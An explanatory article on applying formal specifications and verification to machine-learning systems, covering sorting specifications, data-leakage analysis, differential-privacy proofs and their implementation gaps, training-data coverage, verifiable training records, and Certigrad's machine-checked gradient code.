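# Where Formal Specifications Can Be Applied in a Machine-Learning System

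## What a formal specification is, and the parts of a machine-learning system

A formal specification is a statement in logic or mathematics of what a system must do, precise enough for a machine to check. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification in every case the specification covers. Formal methods, the field that includes both, grew out of work by Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s, and the aircraft industry now uses it routinely. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, an analyser that checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, and CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source.

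A machine-learning system fits this tradition only in part. Most of it is ordinary software, but its central component is a learned function, the input-output function that a trained model computes using numerical weights that no programmer chose. Engineers can specify some parts of the system as exactly as anything in avionics, but for other parts nobody knows what specification to write.

### System, environment and property

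*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives the verification problem three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$ that $S$ must satisfy when it runs in $E$. A verifier returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample (a concrete input or run on which $\Phi$ fails). For a car with automatic emergency braking, $S$ is the car and its software, $E$ is the road and everyone on it, and $\Phi$ might require the car to keep a minimum distance from other objects.

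The verifier may also fail to answer. Rice's theorem rules out any tool that decides correctness for every program. Urban and Miné explain that every tool therefore needs human help, handles only some programs, or sometimes raises a false alarm or never finishes. A formal tool should still be sound, meaning that if it reports that a property holds, the property holds.

Proof is only one use for a specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, separates the statement of what a program should do from the method of checking it. An engineer must first write the statement, and can then test it on a finite list of inputs, evaluate it on every execution in production, or prove it for all possible inputs.

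### Sorting: a complete specification in two clauses

A routine that sorts a list of numbers has about the cleanest specification in computing. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter, gives it in the notation of Coq (now Rocq), a proof assistant: software in which people write programs, theorems and machine-checked proofs. A function $f$ from lists to lists is a correct sorting algorithm if

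$$\forall l.\ \ \mathrm{Permutation}(l, f(l)) \wedge \mathrm{sorted}(f(l)).$$

The output must be a sorted rearrangement of the input. The chapter defines "sorted" recursively. A list with zero or one elements is sorted, and a longer list that begins $x, y$ is sorted if $x \le y$ and the list from $y$ on is sorted.

Both clauses are necessary. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the ordering clause, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation clause. Together the clauses fully determine the output, since a list of numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement. They don't specify an algorithm, so the same definition works for quite different ones. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses it too. The permutation clause can still be defined incorrectly. The paper notes that two lists without repeated elements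 are permutations of each other if each contains every element of the other. For lists with repeats, the same test would wrongly accept [1, 1, 2] as a rearrangement of [1, 2, 2].

Many specifications also need an assumption about the input, called a precondition. The textbook's sort uses a helper that inserts one number into its place in a list, and the helper's precondition is that the list is already sorted. Its postcondition, which must then hold of the output, is that the longer list is sorted too. Such specifications have the form $\forall x, y.\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output, so they allow any output when $P(x)$ is false.

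The 2019 edition of *Insertion Sort* warns students that they "can't prove that you have the right specification". Its remedy is to define sortedness a second time, by comparing the elements at any two positions $i < j$, and to prove the two definitions equivalent. This raises confidence in the specification but doesn't prove it right, and it works because people can describe an ordered list in two independent ways.

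### Why "this image contains a car" has no such definition

The logical form of the specification is just as easy to write for a car detector: for every image $x$, the output $f(x)$ must be "yes" exactly when $x$ contains a car. The difficulty is defining "contains a car" in terms of the program's input, which for a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a grid of 1.8 million numbers. Sortedness can be defined by comparing neighbouring elements, but nobody has a comparable definition for cars. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this as a problem of vocabulary, because a formula in first-order logic needs predicates and functions, and a pixel array is "sub-symbolic", so it supplies none that correspond to objects on a road.

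*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for a car that must avoid pedestrians, where the specification lacks both its set of inputs and its property. The inputs cannot be specified because any grid of numbers is technically an image, but few such grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. The property cannot be specified because checking whether the car avoided every pedestrian requires knowing where the pedestrians are. The paper writes the incomplete specification as $\forall x \in\ ?,\ \Phi?(f(x))$. It adds that anyone with a faultless way to locate the pedestrians from the pixels would already have solved the original problem.

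A specification is useful when checking a result is simpler than producing it. Checking that a list is in order, for example, is far simpler than sorting it. For car recognition, no known checker is simpler than a recogniser.

A requirement can be wrong because of its English wording, before anyone translates it into logic. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of a requirement about "pedestrians", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead fixes the omission, but "person" is no easier to define in terms of pixels.

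Developers turn to machine learning because of this absence. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare a program that computes taxes, where each return is right or wrong, with one that writes captions for photographs, where human judges disagree about what a good caption is. In place of a definition, the developers of a captioner or a car detector collect examples. Each example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output misses the label. Training then searches for weights $w$ that make the following quantity small:

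$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w, (x_i, y_i)\big) + \lambda R(w).$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, and $R$ is a penalty on complicated solutions, weighted by $\lambda$. The white paper counts the dataset as part of the system's specification because the labels are the only available description of what a car is.

This specification is strange compared with the sorting clauses. It covers only $m$ images, and it averages over them, so the total can be low even if the model makes a bad mistake on any one image. Engineers accept this. Kästner and colleagues remark that they would be happy with 30 per cent correct answers on some hard problems, whereas one wrong tax return for a valid input is a bug.

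A specification is hard to write when the task is hard to define, whether or not a neural network performs it. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) includes among the uses of networks learning ordinary programs, such as one that sorts an array. The two sorting clauses specify that network as well as they specify a hand-written sorting routine.

### One model from data to run time

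Suppose a company builds the car detector for its emergency brake, starting with the data. Cameras record streets, annotators mark the cars, and engineers write scripts that clean the images and split them into a training set and a test set. People also write the labelling instructions. A rule such as "no image appears in both sets" is easy to state formally. Stating formally that the labels are right would require a definition of a car, which is missing.

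For the training code, engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the pattern of arithmetic operations it will perform, and write the loss function. They also write code that computes gradients (how the loss changes as each weight changes) and uses them to adjust the weights. AI coding agents now write a growing share of such software, but whoever writes it, training code is text in a programming language that should carry out mathematics someone can write down separately.

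Training produces the weights, a long list of numbers. The architecture and weights together determine the learned function $f_w$, which is precise enough to verify. A simple network is a chain of multiplications, additions and operations such as $\max(0, x)$, and Urban and Miné show how to write it out as a set of exact constraints for a solver. In the terms used above, engineers have all of $S$, though it is very large, but they lack $\Phi$.

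At run time another program loads the weights, feeds camera images to the network and passes its outputs to a controller, which decides when to brake. A monitor may also check for forbidden conditions. Everything except the network, which is a learned function, is conventional software.

Urban and Miné found that most verification methods for machine learning apply to the trained model, and only a few to data preparation or training. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues still saw few approaches that cover the whole pipeline, and noted that it is particularly difficult to state formally what a good dataset is.

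### Requirements on a component and requirements on the whole

A component-level specification is a requirement on one part of the system, such as the neural network. A system-level specification is a requirement on the whole system in its environment. Seshia and colleagues hold that a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write, but that engineers can precisely specify the system around it. For the emergency brake, the system-level requirement is that whenever the car is moving, its distance to every object exceeds a fixed $\Delta$. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, can express this directly. The requirement does not mention pixels or define what a car looks like.

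The argument is good for machines that act in physical space, because physics already defines distance. But part of the difficulty moves into $E$, which must now contain the other cars and some account of what the camera receives from them in order to prove the requirement. Some systems also have no such outer layer. In another of their examples, a network decides on loan applications, and the network is the whole system.

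The same survey sorts the properties that researchers have stated for neural networks, or might state, under eleven headings:

- **System-level requirements**, such as the minimum distance above.
- **Input-output robustness**: small changes to an input leave the answer alone. Local robustness is the version for the neighbourhood of one given input.
- **Input-output relations**: preconditions and postconditions, $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)$.
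- **Semantic invariance**: the answer "car" survives when the car in the image shifts or changes size.
- **Monotonicity**: if one loan applicant earns more than another and all else is equal, the network does not refuse the richer and approve the poorer.
- **Fairness**: for example, the probability of approval does not depend on a sensitive attribute.
- **Distributional assumptions**: inputs at run time come from the same distribution as the training data.
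- **Coverage criteria**: conditions that a set of tests must exercise.
- **Temporal specifications**, for networks with memory and for agents that act over many steps.
- **Specifications on learning algorithms**: requirements on the training method and its code, whatever model comes out.
- **Semantic robustness**: similar scenes, once rendered as images, get similar answers. The authors propose this as a bridge between system and component.

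In their general form, robustness, invariance and monotonicity compare a network's outputs with one another, so nobody has to define a car to write them. They are useful requirements, but a network that outputs "no car" for every image satisfies all three, so even together they do not specify correct car recognition.

### What a proof rests on, and what it cannot reach

Formal proofs have become much easier to produce. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that AI-written formal proof became practical in 2026, and cites Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced 13 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean in 11 days. The harder work now is deciding what to prove and knowing what the proof depends on.

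The trusted base of a proof is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent then attacked the library with over 105 million automatically generated trial runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting program that all compiled Lean code relies on, which is part of the trusted base. It also crashed the part of the library that reads archive files, which had no specification and was outside the proof.

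The trusted base also includes the proof checker. In July 2026 a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's own checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a programming mistake, which his team fixed within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. By October Lean came with four additional checkers. One has a formal proof of consistency, but de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns of possible bugs in the compiler and runtime. For neural networks, the proof's treatment of arithmetic must also be trusted. Urban and Miné point out that exact verification methods usually reason about real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones, so the proof concerns a slightly different function.

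The specification-implementation gap is the difference between the specification and what the system does. The world-specification gap is the difference between the specification and what people need in the world. A proof closes only the first gap, and only to the extent that the trusted base is sound.

Trying to prove a specification exposes some mistakes of this second kind but not others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so anyone who tries to prove it will fail. A specification that is too weak gives no such warning. Lahiri reports one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, without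 repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The braking requirement has a similar weakness, since a car that never moves meets it. Lahiri concludes that the user who wanted the program is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) likewise identifies turning informal intent into the right formal statement as the bottleneck, now that agents are getting better at code and proofs.

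Any claim that someone has verified part of a machine-learning system therefore calls for four questions:

1. Where did the specification come from: a mathematical definition, a law of physics, a trusted older program, or somebody's judgement about what matters?
2. What did anyone prove or check, and for which inputs?
3. What did they have to trust without proof?
4. What did they leave out, either because no one wrote a specification for it or because no one knew how?

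## Training data: leakage, privacy and coverage

Engineers can state several requirements on a car dataset, though they can't formally specify that its labels are right. They want to keep the test images out of training, limit what the finished model reveals about any one person in the dataset, and have pictures from all the conditions in which the car will drive. Whether test images stay out of training is a property of a program, and a tool can check it by analyzing the code. The limit on what a model reveals is an inequality between probabilities, which researchers have proved for particular training methods. Nobody has a satisfactory formal statement of the requirement to cover all driving conditions.

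### Keeping test data out of training

A test set estimates how a model will do on data it has never seen. If test data influenced the training, which data scientists call leakage, the estimate is usually too optimistic. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage, across 30 scientific fields.

Leakage is often indirect. Here is a program of four lines that uses a table of loan amounts:

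```
data = read("loans.csv")
data = scale(data)
train, test = data[rows 1-2], data[rows 3-4]
score = evaluate(fit(train), test)
```

Line 2 rescales every amount to the range from 0 to 1 by computing $(x - \min)/(\max - \min)$, where the minimum and maximum are taken over the whole column. Suppose the amounts are 2, 4, 6 and 10, and someone changes the last one to 18.

| Row | Part | Amount | Scaled | New amount | Scaled again |
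|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | train | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | train | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 3 | test | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | test | 10 | 1 | 18 | 1 |

The training value in row 2 has halved, although only a test row changed. Any model trained on these values has received information about row 4. If the program splits the table first and scales each part separately, the training values are 0 and 1 whatever the test rows contain.

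Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, turn this experiment into a definition. Replace any one row of the input with any other values. The training data may change as a result, or the test data may change, but not both. For a program without randomness, and writing $D[r \leftarrow v]$ for the table $D$ with row $r$ replaced by $v$, the condition is that for every $D$ and $r$

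$$\big(\forall v.\ \mathrm{train}(D[r \leftarrow v]) = \mathrm{train}(D)\big) \ \vee\ \big(\forall v.\ \mathrm{test}(D[r \leftarrow v]) = \mathrm{test}(D)\big).$$

This is related to non-interference, the security property that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. It can be stated without defining what the rows mean, so it works for data whose labels have no definition.

Taken literally, the condition is slightly too strict. Practitioners usually compute the minimum and maximum from the training rows and scale the test rows with the same two numbers. Changing a training row then changes both parts, which violates the condition. This violation is harmless because no information about the test rows reaches the model, and only the flow from test to training does harm.

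No tool can try every possible table, so NBLyzer, the analyser in which Urban and colleagues implemented their method, goes through the code with a summary standing in for each table, a technique called abstract interpretation. Each summary records the source file, columns and range of rows that the table's contents came from, and a "taint" flag for operations that mix information across rows. In the program above, line 1 produces an untainted table from all rows of the file. Line 2 sets the flag, and both halves inherit it in line 3. At line 4, the analyser raises an alarm because the training and test data come from the same file and carry the flag.

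A pen-and-paper proof shows that the method is sound for a small language of table operations. The working tool has a larger trusted base, which includes a hand-made list of the library functions that mix rows. It doesn't handle code generated at run time or aliasing, where two names refer to the same table, though aliasing occurred in only 0.5 per cent of the notebooks studied.

Those notebooks, documents of code cells that a data scientist can run in any order, came from four competitions on the platform Kaggle. The tool could process 2,111 of the 2,413 notebooks, and those had 7,378 possible runs between them. It raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them correct, a precision of 93 per cent. Ten of the 25 were leaks through operations such as scaling, and the other 15 were direct overlaps between training and test data. In one notebook, a single row overlapped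 because the author had misunderstood where a row range ends. Both false alarms arose because two library objects have functions with the same name, only one of which mixes rows. Over 99 per cent of the analyses took less than a second. Urban and colleagues do not report how many leaks the tool missed.

The definition also does not cover similar rows. Two video frames of the same street, taken a tenth of a second apart, are separate rows. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the program satisfies the condition, but the test is still too easy.

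### Refusing a leaking step when the code runs

Some leaks come from how people use the test set. A researcher who trains ten models, scores them all on the test set and reports the best has used test data to choose the model, even though no test row entered a fitting step. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes an earlier static analysis that also looks for this pattern, and it found that leakage was common in public notebooks.

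Roth's library checks for leakage while the program runs. Its eight operations make up a workflow. `split` divides a table into training, validation and test parts, and registers a fingerprint computed from the contents of each. Later operations look up the fingerprint of the data they receive. `fit` raises an error if the data has no registration or belongs to the test part. `evaluate` can score a model on validation data any number of times, but `assess` can score on a given test part only once, and a second call raises an error. The four-line program would fail at line 2, because the library's scaling operation accepts only data that `split` has registered.

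In a companion study of 2,047 datasets, Roth compared clean and leaking workflows on the same data using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Scaling before splitting changed the AUC by less than 0.005, while using test scores to choose among ten candidates inflated it by 0.040. So the one-use rule matters far more on ordinary tables than the ban on scaling before splitting, even though scaling is the textbook leak and the easiest to formalise.

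NBLyzer can analyze ordinary Python before it runs, and its analysis covers all possible input tables. The library, by contrast, checks only calls to its own operations within one session, and users can switch the checks off. It doesn't detect a column computed from the correct answers before the call to `split`, or a "new" test set made by splitting the same table again with a different random seed. The specification is written in structured English and has no soundness proof. Roth also leaves open whether people who use the library leak less in practice.

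The one-use rule is the extreme case of an older method that lets researchers reuse a test set by limiting how much each answer reveals about it. That method is based on differential privacy, which researchers also apply to training.

### Differential privacy: a limit on the influence of one record

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure $M$. In training, $M$ takes a dataset and returns a model's weights. Call two datasets neighbours if one has a single record that the other lacks. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

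$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

An attacker wants to know whether a photograph of Ana's car was in the training data, and inspects the weights to answer yes or no. Let $S$ be the set of weights that lead to a yes, and suppose that 10 per cent of models trained without the photograph fall in $S$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, then $e^{0.5} \approx 1.649$, so at most $1.649 \times 0.1 + 0.00001$, or about 16.5 per cent, of models trained with the photograph fall in $S$. Exchanging $D$ and $D'$ gives a lower limit of about 6.1 per cent. A yes is therefore weak evidence that the photograph was in the training data. The inequality holds for every attacker, even one who has all the other records.

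The term $\delta$ has to be tiny because a procedure can publish the entire dataset with probability $\delta$ and still satisfy the definition, as De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*.

The standard way to train under such a limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the program draws a random batch, computes a gradient for each example, and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ to that length. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. Because one record can change the sum by at most $C$, the noise can mask that record's effect.

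Every step reveals a little more, so a proof has to add up the losses. The formulas that Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, collects show how much depends on the method of adding. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $5C$ and, for simplicity, each step uses the whole dataset. One step is then private with $\varepsilon \approx 0.98$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The basic composition theorem simply adds the parameters, which for 100 steps gives a worthless $\varepsilon = 98$. Rényi differential privacy measures the distance between the two output distributions differently, with an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$. Each step costs $\alpha/50$ on that measure, and the total for $T$ steps converts back to

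$$\varepsilon = \frac{T\alpha}{50} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the best choice is $\alpha \approx 3.4$, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 11.6$ for the same training run and noise. That is still a weak guarantee, but in practice random batches lower $\varepsilon$ further.

Differential privacy does not specify what the model should compute. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same weights is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, and a detector trained on wrong labels can satisfy the definition as well as a good one. The guarantee also depends on what someone chooses to count as one record. If the dataset holds forty photographs of Ana's car and each photograph is a record, the inequality protects each photograph but gives Ana much weaker protection.

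### Machine-checked privacy proofs and the code they describe

Researchers have been verifying differential privacy for more than a decade, but much of that work assumed a perfect source of random noise, which real computers don't have. Programs that approximate Gaussian or Laplace noise with floating-point numbers have caused serious privacy breaches. SampCert, a library that de Medeiros and colleagues built with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, uses whole-number versions of these distributions. The proofs establish that its sampling programs produce exactly the intended distributions. Amazon Web Services uses the resulting code in its differential-privacy service. The team also proved two Laplace samplers correct, which made the code faster because a program can switch between them at run time without risk to privacy.

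The trusted base includes Lean's checker, the source of random bits, and the translator that turns Lean code into deployable code. To keep the translator simple, de Medeiros and colleagues wrote the samplers in a small language with four operators, each of which translates to one simple statement. The definition of privacy covers only outputs, so the theorem does not cover attackers who measure how long the sampler takes.

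SampCert's proofs cover building blocks. Sato comes closer to training by proving, in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, a privacy bound for gradient descent with Gaussian noise and random batches. Sato describes the bound as rough, and it applies to ideal real numbers, not to a running program. A fully verified private training program would need to combine both kinds of result, which neither project does.

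Authors can at least show which axioms are in a proof's trusted base. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) proves in Lean the privacy and accuracy of a method for answering statistical questions about a dataset. The paper includes the output of a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, in this case three from Lean's standard foundation.

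A privacy proof can be correct but describe a different program from the one that runs. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that the usual proof treats the noisy sum of gradients as the output of a training step, whereas the usual program first divides that sum by the batch size or the expected batch size. This can weaken privacy because the divisor depends on the number of records, which differs between neighbouring datasets. Division shrinks the noise, and in a model with many weights an attacker can measure the spread of the noise closely enough to guess the divisor. Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless, since no calculation on a private output alone can make it less private.

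In some settings, an attacker who misses half of the true members wrongly accuses less than 20 per cent of non-members, whereas the usual proof implied more than 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues then attacked the implementations of four published methods and in all four measured more leakage than the proofs allow. This gap between specification and implementation comes from one line of arithmetic, the calculation of the divisor. They used small datasets because tight audits of large ones take too much computation, and because a single record shifts the divisor most when there are few records. Three of the four methods rely on Opacus, Meta's open-source library, whose divisor changed twice between versions 0.13 and 1.5.

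### Covering the conditions of use

A detector trained only on sunny streets may fail in snow, however private its training was and however clean its test set. The people who have to write requirements against this find it hard. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, held ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people who work on machine learning for critical systems. Eight came from five companies, in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics. The researchers sorted the interviewees' statements into 17 challenges, of which eight concern training data:

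| Group | Challenges in specifying training data |
|---|---|
| Missing guidelines for data selection | Selection has lost its connection to requirements; it follows habit; no clear criterion of completeness; no clear measure of variety |
| Unclear design domain | The domain depends on what data is available; the context of use is uncertain |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Standards focus on process; they give no guidance on probabilistic effects in software |

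Requirements for training data can be vague about what the data should cover. In one interview study, an interviewee's team was required to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. One requirement was that images contain a road, but it didn't specify what sort. Five interviewees found little help in their safety standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, gives acceptable fault rates for hardware but, according to one engineer, only a process for software. The researchers interviewed ten people, chosen for their variety, so the study can show that these problems exist in industry but not how common they are.

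Engineers often ask for "representative" data, and at first sight the word is easy to formalise. Let $P_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution that produced the training images and $P_{\text{use}}$ the distribution that the camera will meet on the road. The data is representative within a tolerance $\tau$ if, for every set $A$ of images,

$$|P_{\text{train}}(A) - P_{\text{use}}(A)| \le \tau.$$

The distribution $P_{\text{use}}$ has no definition because it depends on where customers will drive, on next winter's weather and on vehicles that nobody has designed yet. Engineers can draw samples by sending out camera cars, but they must first decide where and when to send them, so checking the dataset against such a sample compares one set of human choices with another. The leakage condition needs no distribution because it covers every possible table. Delseny and colleagues, in their white paper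 on certified systems, list representativeness as one of seven main challenges for certification, separate from the difficulty of specifying the task.

A safety engineer may want data that over-represents rare conditions. If it snows during 1 per cent of driving, a representative sample of 10,000 images has about 100 with snow, and the engineer may well need thousands.

An alternative is to list the conditions. With three kinds of weather, three light levels and three road types, there are 27 combinations, and a script can check that the dataset has at least 100 images of each. This is a formal specification, but people still have to choose the attributes and decide which images to label "dusk". The number of combinations also grows quickly, and ten attributes with three values each give 59,049. Meeting the count doesn't ensure variety, since a hundred frames of one street can satisfy it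 for a combination. The check can also be circular, given the finding that the design domain depends on the available data. A team that draws up its list from the images it already has will find that they cover the list.

*Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) presents a method for proving the code of ordinary data pipelines correct before any data arrives. Whether the real inputs satisfy the proof's assumptions must still be checked at run time.

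### Proving which data a run used

Suppose the company publishes its dataset, and an outsider wants to know whether the training run used that data and nothing else. The outsider can't establish this from the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that tests on a trained model can't reliably confirm or rule out that it learned from a particular record. The trainer therefore has to produce evidence during the run.

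*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does this without assuming the trainer is honest. For every update, it records fingerprints of the weights before, the batch of data, and the weights after. Each record also includes a code derived from the previous record, so nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain. The fingerprint taken after one update must match the one taken before the next. The system also repeats a random selection of updates and compares the results. To fingerprint billions of weights with less computation, it multiplies them by a fixed matrix that yields far fewer numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that any change this fingerprint misses must alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to detect when the update is repeated.

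The guarantee is probabilistic, and it is stronger when a trainer inserts more false updates. As a simplified case, suppose that only repetition can expose a false update and that the system repeats 1 per cent of updates at random. A trainer who inserts one false update has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, but with 500 false updates the chance falls to $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent.

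For a model with 2 billion parameters, recording added at most 19 per cent to running time and 11 per cent to memory use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, would require less trust but much more computation. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, a two-hundredth of the size. Akgül and colleagues cover only the fine-tuning of a small set of added weights. They report that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds and the final check takes under a fifth of a second.

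The faster method has a larger trusted base. Besides standard cryptography, it relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify it. If the trainer publishes only the weights and keeps the training data private, the system still protects against undeclared extra data but no longer against false claims that some data was excluded.

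An outsider can therefore learn whether particular data went into a run. The match is exact, so a cropped photograph or a reworded test question counts as different data. The certificate does not show whether the labels are right or, for a language model, whether the correct tokens counted towards the loss. It also does not show whether the training code is correct. Each repeated update runs the code that the trainer declared, so if that code computes the wrong gradient, the repeat produces the same wrong gradient and the certificate remains valid.

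## Gradient code: Certigrad and TorchLean

Once engineers write down a loss, calculus determines its gradient, so whether training code computes the right gradient has an exact answer even when the model's task has no definition. The specification for a car detector's gradient code is short and doesn't mention cars. For every network and every setting of the weights, the program must return the derivative of the loss.

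A proof is useful here because gradient bugs are hard to notice. A wrong gradient may only slow training down or make the model slightly worse, and noisy data or a poor choice of architecture can do the same. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a fault in Theano, a machine-learning library then almost ten years old. The loss of one model kept diverging midway through training. The developers ran experiments and compared Theano with other systems before they agreed that an implementation error was the likely cause, and they had not found it when the paper appeared.

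Some of these errors are made in hand derivations, before any code is written. Programmers often replace an integral with a formula they derived themselves to save computing time. In one of the paper's examples, the programmer needs the average log-density that a standard Gaussian assigns to samples from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In one dimension, the programmer's formula is $-\frac{1}{2}(\sigma^2 - \mu^2 + \ln 2\pi)$, where the minus sign before $\mu^2$ should be a plus. With $\mu = \sigma = 1$, it gives about $-0.92$ instead of $-1.92$. The program still runs normally, and the only visible symptom is disappointing plots.

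### A failed proof that supplies the right formula

Selsam and colleagues wrote Certigrad in Lean, so the program, its specification and the proof are all in one language. They called it the first use of machine-checked proof to develop a machine-learning system. There was at least one earlier proof about gradient code. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) mentions a Coq proof about a tool that differentiates a subset of FORTRAN programs.

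A small example from the Certigrad paper shows how the method finds mistakes. The softplus function, $\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, is a common ingredient of neural networks. A function $f$ computes its gradient correctly if

$$\forall x.\ \ f(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\,\mathrm{softplus}(x).$$

Suppose a programmer writes $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^x)$ and tries to prove that it meets this specification. Lean displays what remains to be proved after each command:

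1. The programmer expands the specification. Lean now requires a proof that $f(x)$ equals the derivative of softplus for every $x$.
2. The programmer fixes an arbitrary $x$.
3. The programmer expands the definitions of $f$ and softplus, which leaves $\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{d}{dx}\log(1+e^x)$.
4. A command applies the known derivative rules for logarithms, exponentials, sums and constants, which leaves $\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$.

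Nobody can prove the last line, because it is false for every $x$ except 0. At 0 both sides are one half, so a test at that point would have passed. At $x = \pi$ the left side is about 0.041 and the right side about 0.959. The right side is the true derivative, so the programmer copies it into the program, and the proof then succeeds. The programmer could also have started the proof without a formula and read the derivative off the last line.

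Shahin's Lean command automates this for functions of one variable. It returns a derivative, a condition under which the derivative is valid, and a proof that Lean checks. For $\log(3/x)$, the returned derivative equals $-1/x$ and the condition amounts to $x \neq 0$. The command handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. One of the 500 results was useless because no $x$ satisfies its condition, which makes the theorem vacuously true. The function contained the factor $84 + (-84)$ inside a logarithm, so the condition required a product with a zero factor to be non-zero.

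### Certigrad's main theorem

Certigrad handles models that make random choices. Such a model is a stochastic computation graph: each node either computes a value from earlier nodes or draws a random one, and the loss is the average, over all the random draws, of the sum of the values at the graph's final nodes. The main theorem concerns `bprop`, the program that computes gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g, \theta, X_{1:n})\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g, X_{1:n})\big].$$

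The symbols have these meanings:

- $g$ is the graph, and $\theta$ is its parameter. The paper states the theorem for one parameter to keep the notation simple, but the system handles many.
- $X_{1:n}$ are the values at the graph's $n$ nodes in one run.
- $\mathrm{cost}$ adds up the values at the final nodes.
- $\mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}$ is the average over every random choice the graph can make when its parameter is $\theta$.
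- $\nabla_\theta$ is the derivative with respect to $\theta$.

The left side is the program's average answer, and the right side is the true gradient of the average loss. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when its average equals the true value. For example, suppose a graph draws $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes the loss $(\theta + \epsilon)^2$. The average loss is $\theta^2 + 1$, so the true gradient at $\theta = 3$ is 6. A run with $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives $2(3 + 0.5) = 7$, and a run with $\epsilon = -0.5$ gives 5. Both answers are wrong, but the average over all $\epsilon$ is exactly 6.

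The theorem does not bound the variance of the gradient estimates, so a program whose gradients are too noisy to be useful could still satisfy it. Developers usually reduce the noise by rewriting the model by hand, so Selsam and colleagues also verified two such rewrites. One replaces part of the loss with an exact formula. The other draws from a standard Gaussian and scales and shifts the result, so that the random draw no longer depends on the parameters.

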